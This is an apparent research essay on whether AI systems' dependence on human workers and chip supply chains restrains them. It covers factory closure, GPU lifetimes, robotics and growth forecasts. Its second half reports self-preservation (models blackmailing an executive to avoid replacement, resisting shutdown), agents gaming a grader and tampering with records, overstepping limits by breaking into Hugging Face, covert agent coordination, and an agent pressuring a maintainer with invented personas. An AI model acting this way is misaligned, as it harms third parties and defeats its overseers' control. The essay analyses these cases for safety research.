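Much of what chip factory workers know isn't in any manual. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, says that if everyone in the chip industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan each know details such as which settings keep a particular machine working. Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, replies that companies would profit from automating these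 jobs, so AIs may learn the details while people still do the work. She also thinks a capable enough AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Cotra is more convincing about AIs learning from people than about them learning by trial and error. Some mistakes in a chip fab show up only when a batch is finished months later, and thinking faster doesn't shorten that wait. AIs could run many trials at once, but they would need many working machines to do it. If they learn from people instead, fab workers will have taught them, as an ordinary part of the job, to run fabs without human workers.

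### Closure

In engineering, a self-reproducing factory's *closure* is the share of its own parts that it can make. John von Neumann worked out in the late 1940s how a machine could copy itself. His design has a constructor that builds whatever a set of instructions describes, a copier for instructions, and a controller that runs both. The constructor builds a new constructor, copier and controller from the instructions. The copier then duplicates the instructions, and the controller puts the duplicate into the new machine. Because the machine can copy its instructions without interpreting them, they needn't contain a complete description of themselves, which would have to include a description of that description, and so on forever.

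But von Neumann imagined his machine floating among ready-made parts and didn't address where they came from. In the summer of 1980, a NASA team took up that question and sketched a factory on the Moon that would start from a 100-tonne seed, dig up lunar soil and build a copy of itself within a year. The team thought it would be very difficult for the factory to make everything it needed, and considered importing a few parts that are hard to make, such as electronics.

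Closure by mass can be misleading because it counts a tonne of gravel the same as a tonne of chips. A 10,000-tonne factory that can make 99 per cent of its own mass still needs 100 tonnes from outside for each copy. If those 100 tonnes are steel beams of an unusual size, the factory could probably change the design and do without them. But if they include the processors that control its robots, the factory can only produce robot bodies that don't move once the outside supply stops.

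A stockpile only postpones the problem. If each copy of the factory needs 5,000 processors and the first factory starts with 50,000 spare, those spares are enough for ten copies. If the number of factories doubles every year, the spares run out in the fourth year. The RepRap, a 3D printer that can print many of its own plastic parts, has the same problem on a small scale, because its owner still has to buy the motors and circuit boards.

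The argument from dependence requires only that people keep control of a small part of the supply chain that machines can't make or replace. For example, machines could take over all production of steel, cement and copper, which make up most of a data centre's materials by weight, and still be no closer to making a chip.

### How long the existing processors would last

An embargo on chips would leave an AI with the processors it already had. If a share *f* of them fails each year and nobody replaces any, the share left after *t* years is

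(1 − f)^t.

If 9 per cent fail each year (f = 0.09), roughly half still work after seven years (0.91⁷ ≈ 0.52) and about a tenth after 24 years.

The 9 per cent figure comes from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs. Over 54 days, faulty GPUs caused 148 interruptions and faulty GPU memory caused another 72. TrendForce, a market-research firm, repeats a calculation that, at this rate, the interruptions in a year would equal about 9 per cent of the number of GPUs. However, an interruption does not necessarily mean that a GPU has permanently failed.

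*Leto* (2026), which describes software for recovering from faults, points out that many faults stop a job without damaging the hardware. For example, Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports ten faults with Nvidia error codes over 55 days in a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs. The TrendForce arithmetic would turn these into a failure rate of 13 per cent a year, but Nvidia's recommended remedy for each was to restart a program, reset the GPU or reboot the machine.

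*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives newer figures from Meta, for a job on about 32,000 GPUs. It reports 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers and traces about 32 per cent of them to GPUs or their memory. With the usual eight GPUs to a server, the interruptions traced to GPUs or their memory amount to about 3.3 per cent of the GPUs a year, roughly a third of the older figure. Both figures count interruptions.

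Counts of hardware that needed replacing are rarer. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes a year of running 128 second-hand Nvidia V100 GPUs, a model from 2017. Eight of the 58 incidents required a new device: five CPUs, two network cards and only one GPU.

The longest record of GPU failures comes from the American supercomputer Titan, which ran for nearly seven years until 2019. *SSH-Net* (2026), a statistical study, reports that 4,220 of 19,319 GPUs, or 22 per cent, had at least one serious failure. That averages about 3.5 per cent a year, though the true rate was probably a little higher because some GPUs were installed later. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, uses a rate of 30 per cent a year, based on Titan's GPUs lasting about 2.8 years on average before failing. The two rates are hard to reconcile unless the 2.8-year average leaves out the GPUs that never failed.

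| Source of the rate | Failing each year | Left after 7 years | Time until half are left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3 job | 9% | 52% | 7 years |
| Meta's later job | 3.3% | 79% | 21 years |
| Titan, by counting failures | 3.5% | 78% | 19 years |
| Titan, as GATE reads it | 30% | 8% | 2 years |

The lower rates look more plausible, although nobody has run the newest AI processors for long enough to be sure. The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traces the popular claim that these GPUs last three years at most to an anonymous source. He points out that the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100 GPUs, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. Big cloud companies spread the cost of their GPUs over six years, according to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation*, but that figure is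 a financial judgement, not a measure of when the hardware fails. Owners often replace working processors because newer ones do more with the same electricity, but an AI that couldn't get newer ones would have a strong reason to keep using the old ones.

However, all these figures come from buildings that people maintain. Titan's GPUs lasted longest at the bottom of each cabinet, where the cold air came in, so poor cooling would probably shorten their lives. Whole machines also fail more often than the GPUs inside them. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites an IBM report of monthly hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent, with many failures needing repair by the manufacturer. Without technicians, an AI might lose its pumps and power supplies long before it lost half its processors.

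An AI could also compensate for failed processors by making its code more efficient. Cotra suggests that AIs might at first grow in number this way alone. With 9 per cent of processors failing each year, AIs would have to become about 10 per cent more efficient each year to keep the same number of copies running. AI developers have improved efficiency much faster than that in recent years, though an AI can't keep making such gains indefinitely.

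Durable processors weaken an embargo as a threat. Take each period in the model of repeated choice to be one year, and suppose that people catch half of all breaches and respond by refusing to sell the agent any more chips, but can't cut its power. The agent keeps a supply worth 1 in the first year and loses 9 per cent of it every year after that. With d = 0.95, its outside option is

F = 1 + (0.95 × 0.91) + (0.95 × 0.91)² + … ≈ 7.4.

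The threat then outweighs a temptation of at most 0.5 × 0.95 × (20 − 7.4), or about 6, compared with 9.5 for an agent that loses everything at once. If only 3.3 per cent of the processors fail each year, F rises from 7.4 to about 12.3 and the maximum falls to 3.7. The threat would be even weaker for an agent that expected to learn how to make chips before its old ones wore out.

### What robots do in factories now

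The International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024. Most are arms that repeat the same movement in one place. A machine that maintains a power station would have to go up to unfamiliar equipment, open it and find a loose connector.

Humanoid robots get the most attention. Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, said it shipped more than 5,500 in 2025, and its child-sized G1 sells for about $13,500 (Binder, 2026, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*). Many of the buyers are universities and laboratories, so shipments are a poor guide to how much useful work the robots do.

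Reports from actual production are more modest. In November 2025 the American company Figure said that its robots had worked about 1,250 hours at a BMW plant in South Carolina and loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding, or about 72 an hour. The robots did only this task, in a place that engineers had prepared for it. Figure said the forearm failed most often. In January 2026 an executive of UBTech, another Chinese manufacturer, told the *Financial Times* that its humanoids were 30 to 50 per cent as productive as people, and only at certain jobs, such as stacking boxes. The same month, Elon Musk said that Tesla's factories were not yet using its Optimus robot in any material way.

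Factories that supposedly run without people still employ some. At the Japanese company Fanuc, robots build other robots unattended for up to 30 days at a time, after which somebody has to collect the products and restock the parts. A Philips factory in the Netherlands made electric razors with 128 robots and nine people who checked the results. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, moves wafers around its fabs automatically but still employs more than 80,000 people.

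Researchers disagree about what limits robots most. Cotra thinks it's mostly their intelligence, as it was with self-driving cars. Binder agrees and points out that people have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, so a fairly simple machine can do skilled work if something intelligent controls it. He adds that amputees have farmed and welded with a hook that has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch.

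Lee thinks robots' bodies are a problem too. A robot can dance because dancing is mostly physics, but picking something up without crushing it takes the right amount of force, which people gauge with the many touch sensors in their hands. He worries even more about wear. A robot whose elbow motor fails after a week has to go back to the factory, whereas a human body can work for decades and heals when it's cut.

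Binder's examples answer the point about hands better than the point about wear, because the amputee could still mend the hook and a technician could service the remote-controlled arm. A robot workforce would have to spend some of its time repairing itself. If each robot could work for 100 hours before it needed 20 hours of repair by another robot, a sixth of the workforce would be maintaining the rest. If it needed 100 hours of repair, half of them would be, and at 1,000 hours, almost all of them would be. Better software could make repairs quicker, but designing a motor that lasts takes testing.

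### How fast machines could take over the rest

*The industrial explosion*, published by the research organisation Forethought in 2025, describes three stages. First, AIs direct human workers, which the paper suggests could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Next, robots replace the workers, and robot factories build more robot factories, doubling about once a year at first. Finally, extremely small machines might copy themselves within days or weeks.

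Binder estimates a similar speed for robot factories using a different method. He starts from US government tables that record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017, and assumes that AI can do all the work people do. Today most output goes to consumption, partly because extra factories would have no workers to staff them. An automated economy could also build the robots to run new factories, so it could reinvest nearly all its output. He calculates that its physical output could then double roughly every year, or every 20 months if it reinvested only half.

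Binder estimates that after such an AI arrived, electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time, because the industry is already large and expanding it takes a lot of capital. The number of robots would grow from almost none to tens of millions within a few years. He expects investors to supply the money, because a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of $30-an-hour labour would pay for itself in six weeks.

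The calculation shows that ordinary industrial equipment can reproduce quickly if nothing is missing, but it can't show whether anything is missing. A table of purchases records how many dollars' worth of chips a car industry uses, but not whether a robot can realign the mirrors in a lithography machine. Binder assumes that it can, by assuming that AI can do all human work.

Energy might also slow growth. A reader of the Forethought essay objects that solar-powered factories could not double as fast as it suggests. If a solar panel takes a year to produce the energy used to make it, it can supply the energy for only one more panel a year, even if all its output goes to making panels. Binder allows for something like this, and thinks an economy that gave up fossil fuels would double in about two years instead of one.

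He also considers the possibility that machines can't do some tasks. If people still had to do one task in 20, he argues, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because people freed from the other 19 could do the remaining one. That's a good answer to doubts about growth, but it also supports the argument from dependence. Until machines could do that one essential task, even an economy 20 times as large would stop without people.

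Cotra and Lee disagree about how long that would be. In January 2026 Cotra wrote that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. She argued that chipmakers and AI companies would race to automate everything they could, and doubted that regulation or physical obstacles would delay them by more than a couple of years once the technology was good enough. If suppliers were slow, she argued, AI companies could do the suppliers' work themselves.

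Lee gives machines a less than 10 per cent chance of becoming self-sufficient within 20 years. His central estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens. Six years earlier, he had reported on Starship, a company whose small robots deliver lunch at about four miles an hour. The robots worked well and seemed likely to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since, but that still hasn't happened, apparently because of maintenance and thin profits. Lee expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to get from a good humanoid prototype to hundreds of millions of cheap, repairable robots.

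Lee's examples are fair warnings about industries where automation saves a little money, but they may be less relevant to chipmaking, where demand exceeds supply and a company could earn a fortune by removing a bottleneck. Lee replies that fabs have already automated most of their routine work, and the remaining workers are there because their work isn't routine. Neither Lee nor Cotra knows how many people the AI industry needs, and Cotra would like somebody to map the whole supply chain and count them.

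People could do more before AI stopped depending on them if the longer forecast is right. In fifty years, they could watch many generations of AI under different conditions, whereas ten years might pass before anyone had agreed on what to look for. Richards and colleagues also expect people to have chances to intervene during this time, but there would be far fewer if Cotra is right.

### Hiring people in the meantime

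An AI can pay people to do physical work before robots are able to do it. Cotra imagines workers wearing head cameras and earpieces, doing whatever an AI tells them. They wouldn't need to know how a chip factory works. Lee thinks this would be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. Many probably would for good pay. Warehouse workers already follow spoken instructions through a headset as they walk from shelf to shelf.

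The first steps toward AI systems employing people have been small. In a test that OpenAI described in 2023, its GPT-4 model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle that websites use to block robots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it said it had poor eyesight. In February 2026, a website called RentAHuman invited AI agents to hire people for errands and other physical tasks. A *Wired* reporter who signed up found that much of the work was publicity for AI companies. Binder compares watching an AI run a small shop to watching a child run a lemonade stand, so these agents couldn't yet employ the people needed to keep a power station running.

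Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, and thinks a heavily automated supply chain might eventually need only thousands. Lee thinks it would need far more, because the jobs that robots can't do are spread all over the world. For example, if a mine in Chile needs a person for 1 per cent of the work, that person has to be at the mine.

An AI that needs 30 million people to maintain it can't bribe or frighten all of them, but losing one would hardly affect it. If it needed only 3,000, every refusal would affect it, but it would have far fewer people to win over. Cotra worries that a small group of willing or coerced helpers could then sustain an AI that everyone else wanted to stop. If the number of people needed halved every year, it would fall from 30 million to 3,000 in about 13 years. If it halved every five years, that would take about 66 years.

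An AI that employs people has good reasons to learn some of their norms. Workers leave if it pays them late, lies about the danger of a job or insults them, and they warn others. This fits step 5 of the argument from dependence quite well, since the sanctions come quickly and from many people. But the AI could, without breaking any norm, have the same workers build its robots and solar farms, and it would need the workers a little less each month.

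That makes its good conduct in the meantime weak evidence of what it will do later. Suppose that an observer thinks it equally likely that an AI has internalised norms and that it is complying only until it can manage alone. An AI with internalised norms gets through a year without a serious breach 99 per cent of the time. An AI that is waiting manages it 98 per cent of the time, because it can't afford to lose its workers. After ten clean years, the odds that the AI has internalised norms have risen from 1 to

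(0.99 / 0.98)¹⁰ ≈ 1.11,

which raises the probability only from 50 to 53 per cent.

A single year in which the AI could have cheated without losing anything would be much more informative, provided the AI believed the opportunity was real. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI with internalised norms had a 95 per cent chance of behaving well throughout such a year, and an AI waiting for a safe chance to cheat had a 20 per cent chance. One year of good behaviour would then raise the probability that the AI had internalised the norms from 50 to 83 per cent. People who want to know what an AI will do without them should therefore probably make it slightly less dependent on them, in a way they can reverse, and watch what it does.

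Cotra suggests watching instead for steps that an AI takes towards self-sufficiency. Such steps would be suspicious if the AI took them secretly, but hard to interpret if it took them openly, because she forecasts that companies will be ordering robots and automating power stations as fast as they can anyway.

She also expects a period in which nobody can tell whether AIs are self-sufficient. People would still do odd jobs in the supply chain, and it would be unclear whether anything could replace them. An AI might be just as unsure. A cautious AI would keep treating people well for longer than it needed to. If it was overconfident, it might turn on people and then break down because it lacked a part that only workers at a factory in Japan knew how to make, too late to help anyone it had already harmed.

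## AI agents that broke rules while dependent on their operators

Depending on humans has not been enough to make AI agents always follow human norms. Today's agents have almost no alternative to relying on their operators. They run on computers that a company or an institute controls, and their operators can stop, retrain or replace them at any time. They mostly follow human norms in everyday use, but in tests since 2025, some have resorted to blackmail, broken into another company's servers and lied to strangers.

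### Blackmail in an invented company

In June 2025 Anthropic published a study by Aengus Lynch and colleagues that tested what 16 models from several companies do when their operators plan to replace them. Each model managed the email of an invented firm and had the goal of promoting American industry. The messages showed that an executive was going to replace the model that afternoon with a system that had a different goal, and that the executive was having an affair.

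Nobody suggested blackmail, but many of the models threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the replacement. The rates for some of them, out of 100 runs each, were:

| Model | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |
| o3 (adapted scenario) | 9% |
| o4-mini (adapted scenario) | 1% |

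The threat of losing its supply restrains an agent only if behaving well would keep the supply coming. Here the executive was going to switch the model off whatever it did, so it had nothing to lose by misbehaving. It could also put pressure on the executive, who controlled its supply. Several models still used blackmail when the replacement would share their goal, which suggests that they weren't only protecting the goal. When the researchers removed both the replacement and the conflict of goals, blackmail almost disappeared. Telling the models not to use personal information as leverage reduced blackmail but didn't stop it.

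Critics called the scenario contrived, and Anthropic partly agreed. It had removed most of the other ways to prevent the replacement and had made the affair hard to miss. The model may have been continuing a plot like those of the thrillers in its training data. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real and in 7 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. In July 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared research of this kind with the ape-language studies of the 1970s, which relied too much on striking anecdotes and described animals too readily in human terms. The comparison is a little harsh, because Anthropic's study had control conditions. But the study provides little evidence of how often a model would resort to blackmail in actual use, and Anthropic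 knew of no real case.

Newer models do much better. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had completed this test without blackmailing anyone. However, the scenario was famous by then, and a model may behave well only because it recognises the test. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signs that Claude Sonnet 4.5 thought it was being tested, it misbehaved somewhat more often.

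### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked a real company. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to use a particular flaw in a program to obtain a hidden piece of data. The agents were supposed to work alone, without the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the tasks, some of which were impossible.

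Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating its agents. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages on a shared server, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They got deep into its systems and copied some private material.

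About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol with its filters against hacking switched off.

The agents used computers outside OpenAI as a base for the attack, but they still ran on OpenAI's own machines. They were therefore completely dependent on OpenAI, but that didn't keep them from attacking. Early on 12 July a large group of them stopped at the same moment, and the investigators couldn't establish why. The group included all 11 of the agents that had done most to coordinate the attack, which then faded. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

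### What the agents wanted

Wijk and colleagues later found that agents often knew the attack was outside their task, and that most were trying to find out how the test was marked. Early accounts had said that the agents were looking for the test's answers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had searched Hugging Face's datasets for solutions and may not have thought of this as cheating.

The agents had already worked out the hidden data for their tasks by a forbidden method. But they had read a paper describing ExploitGym and believed that an automatic marker would check how they had got the data and fail them, so they looked for ways to fool it. An analysis of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time classified about 60 as mainly interested in the marking and about 30 as mainly interested in solutions or other agents' records. OpenAI gives more weight to the search for solutions.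 The two motives overlapped, and in both cases the agents wanted to pass.

OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents broke into another company to escape a sanction that didn't exist, when they could have passed by handing in what they had.

This fits poorly with step 5 of the argument from dependence, which says that an agent learns to comply because it expects sanctions. These agents expected sanctions, and many responded by trying to falsify the evidence. At least a fifth of the agents whose records the investigators read showed a clear interest in tampering with those records, and about 7 per cent succeeded on a small scale. This behaviour matches quite well Byrnes's prediction that "it's bad to lie" would turn into "it's bad to get caught lying".

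A small calculation with invented numbers shows why an impossible task makes this worse. Suppose that a pass is worth 1 and a fail 0. Honest work succeeds with probability *h*. Cheating succeeds with probability *k* unless the marker notices, which happens with probability *p*. Cheating is then worth

(1 − p)k.

With k = 0.5 and p = 0.5, cheating is worth 0.25, so an agent with h = 0.3 does better to work honestly. If the task is impossible, h = 0 and the agent does better to cheat. This is true even if the marker catches nine cheats in ten, because cheating is still worth 0.05 and an agent caught cheating ends up no worse off than an honest agent that fails. If the agent earns 0.3 for reporting that the task is broken, it does better to report it, even if the marker catches only half of the cheats.

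In ExploitGym, 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. OpenAI says it is extending the use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

The research model's earlier training also mattered. OpenAI found that during a training run that contributed to the model, agents increasingly probed the limits of their environment and looked for hidden files, and that training then reinforced this behaviour. Unauthorised messages between agents also increased. The model was therefore rewarded for breaking rules in the part of its history that most resembles learning from experience. Agents learn from the rewards and sanctions they actually receive, which may differ from those their operators intended.

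### Whether the agents restrained one another

The agents mostly spread the misconduct. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began. Over 90 per cent of them joined the attack, and newcomers joined almost as soon as they found the board. One agent gave its reasons as "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

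Another agent thought it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real systems, and paused. Then it received a message from a different agent telling it to go ahead and giving it six minutes. It treated this as authorisation and carried on.

The agents had, in a way, become a society with its own norms. They divided up the work and claimed parts of it. They asked each other to hold off using shared equipment, and waited for permission or a veto. They often did as they were asked, though some ignored requests and others complained about this. Few seemed to leave the hard work to others. Some gave up their own chance of passing so the group could learn something. One promised to run an experiment that would probably ruin its task, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise because the results could save hundreds. In its last recorded reasoning, the reluctant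 agent favoured running the experiment.

Many of the volunteers thought they had already failed, which makes their loyalty less impressive. It also didn't come from needing one another for power or repairs. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised cooperation grew out of training in which agents were supposed to work together. This suggests that developers can teach an agent something like a social disposition, but these agents showed it towards each other and hardly at all towards the people they depended on.

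Agents did sometimes restrain their peers. One proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and sought the other agents' consent. Another vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to get around security), and the first agent obeyed. The agent that vetoed the email had probably taken part in the attack. A few agents refused any involvement in the attack, and OpenAI reports that some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

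None of the agents reported the problem to a human. The investigators searched about 1,300 records and found between three and six agents that had considered doing so. Some of these said that it wasn't their job or that they had no way to report the problem, and others reported it to the message board instead. Simulated societies suggest that a group's norms follow the reactions of whoever answers its members. That fits this case, because hundreds of other agents replied on the board within minutes and no human was reading it.

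These findings are uncertain partly because the records were so long that the investigators had to leave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part. The investigators caught the copies making mistakes and judging the agents' conduct too charitably. They didn't catch the copies lying, but they aren't confident that they would have.

### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

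Later that month AISI found similar conduct in much smaller numbers. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 attempts by seven models at a hacking exercise on a simulated network. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the attempts, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
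|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

That is 21 per cent of the runs for Mythos 5 and 3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These aren't reliable estimates of how often each model would misbehave, because most of the actions came from one long effort by a single agent, and later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left for them. The clean record of the other five models is also weak evidence, because they had only about nine runs each. An agent that broke the rules in one run out of ten would get through nine runs without doing so 39 per cent of the time.

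In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's volunteer maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the agent, it edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of lasting harm.

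The agent quickly met with public disapproval, the sort of social pressure that the argument from dependence relies on, and learned from it to hide what it had done. But it didn't depend on the people whose norms it broke. It depended on AISI, which didn't yet know what had happened. That dependence gave the agent a reason to respect those people only so far as AISI would act on their behalf.

AISI had also made misconduct more likely. Faulty instructions led some of the agents to think that no permitted solution existed, and nobody had told them to leave real people alone. But some agents misbehaved even though they had everything they needed to solve the exercise properly. AISI can't yet say how far the agents understood that the people were real.

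### How the operators responded

A security alert went off on 28 July, and AISI staff stopped all the runs within about an hour.

OpenAI was much slower, at least at first. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using a message board, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs the company missed or didn't act on. In early July, after the agents' traffic crashed the server they were using, engineers repaired it and happened to erase the board. They treated this as a security fault because the people in charge didn't know what the agents had been doing. New agents built another board within days. OpenAI later found that the system it uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, but nobody had switched it on for these tests.

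So *p* in the model of repeated choice was low, even though the operator owned the machines and recorded almost everything. Hardly any agents seem to have thought about hiding from humans, and they may not have needed to hide.

OpenAI's next penalties were heavier. It shut down the research model and cut off access to it, even for its own researchers. In August it paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company also moved resources to safety. In September another research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models.

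OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after pausing it, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. Some succeeded, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. METR and Redwood Research said in October that they had found more weaknesses during an earlier review, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups haven't verified this.

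These pauses are evidence that a company will accept losses to restrain its AI, at least after a public scandal. In August OpenAI said that the first pause and the accompanying safety work had been costly and had delayed its research. But pausing was an easier decision than cutting off a system that the economy relied on, because a research model has no customers and the September pause lasted less than two weeks.

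### Whether later models learned anything

The agents that attacked Hugging Face learned nothing from the pauses, because their runs had ended and OpenAI had permanently shut down the model that most of them ran on. A training pause isn't unpleasant for a model either, since nothing happens to it. The pause mainly gives people time to change what they teach the next model.

There is some evidence that such teaching works. In its May 2026 report on blackmail, Anthropic described training a model on examples of good behaviour in situations like the test. This reduced misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent, but the rate fell to 3 per cent when the examples also explained the values behind the behaviour. Anthropic also got good results by training a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas, although this training looked nothing like the test. That is more encouraging for step 6, in which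 an agent takes up norms as its own, than if the model had merely memorised the right answer. But the models learned from explanations that people had chosen for them, without any threat to cut off their power.

No comparable result exists yet for the break-in. OpenAI is developing training that teaches agents to distrust instructions from unauthorised peers and to stay within their permissions over long tasks. It says that its next generation of models already includes many of these advances, but it hasn't published a comparison of models trained with and without them. The September escape suggests that the problem persisted through the summer, although OpenAI may have trained that model largely before the new methods were ready.

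Later models will probably also be trained on news reports of these incidents. A model might learn from them that operators shut down systems that break out, or it might equally learn that AI agents break out. Anthropic suspects that stories about AIs desperate to survive taught its older models to blackmail people.

### How far these cases test the argument

Unlike an experience-learning agent, which learns only from rewards, these agents knew human norms from text and could often say which ones they were breaking. But an experience-learning agent could learn from being punished, whereas most of today's models stop learning when their training ends. An agent in the July tests could remember its own run and read the board, but a sanction against it couldn't teach the next agent anything unless somebody told that agent about it.

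The agents also had no later supply to lose, because each run ended when the agent handed in its work. In the model, this means V was close to zero, so a threat could outweigh only a very small temptation. Agents might behave better if they kept their reputation and access from one job to the next.

It is also unclear whether such systems care about continuing to run. In 2025 the research group Palisade reported that OpenAI's o3 sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down, including in 7 of 100 runs where it had been told to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that the model had conflicting instructions, and that it complied when they told it clearly that the shutdown took priority. Palisade then found other models that resisted despite clearer instructions. In the Hugging Face case, several agents knowingly risked ending their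 own runs to help others. But thousands of copies of the same model were running at the time, so an agent that cared about the model's survival could have made the same choice.

All of these cases came from tests that made misconduct easier. When OpenAI repeated the ExploitGym test with the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally runs with, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some comparisons. This is reassuring about ChatGPT, but it also means that the model's good behaviour depended heavily on the instructions and software around it. Behaviour that comes from an internalised norm shouldn't depend so heavily on them.

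Ordinary use involves far more interactions than any of these tests. By July 2025 people were sending ChatGPT about 18 billion messages a week, according to a study by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, and nearly all of them were for tasks like drafting emails and explaining homework. If one message in a million led to serious misconduct, there would be 18,000 cases a week. Nothing reported so far suggests a problem on that scale. But a model that is helping with homework has little to gain by breaking a norm, so billions of polite answers are very weak evidence of what it would do when it had a lot to gain.
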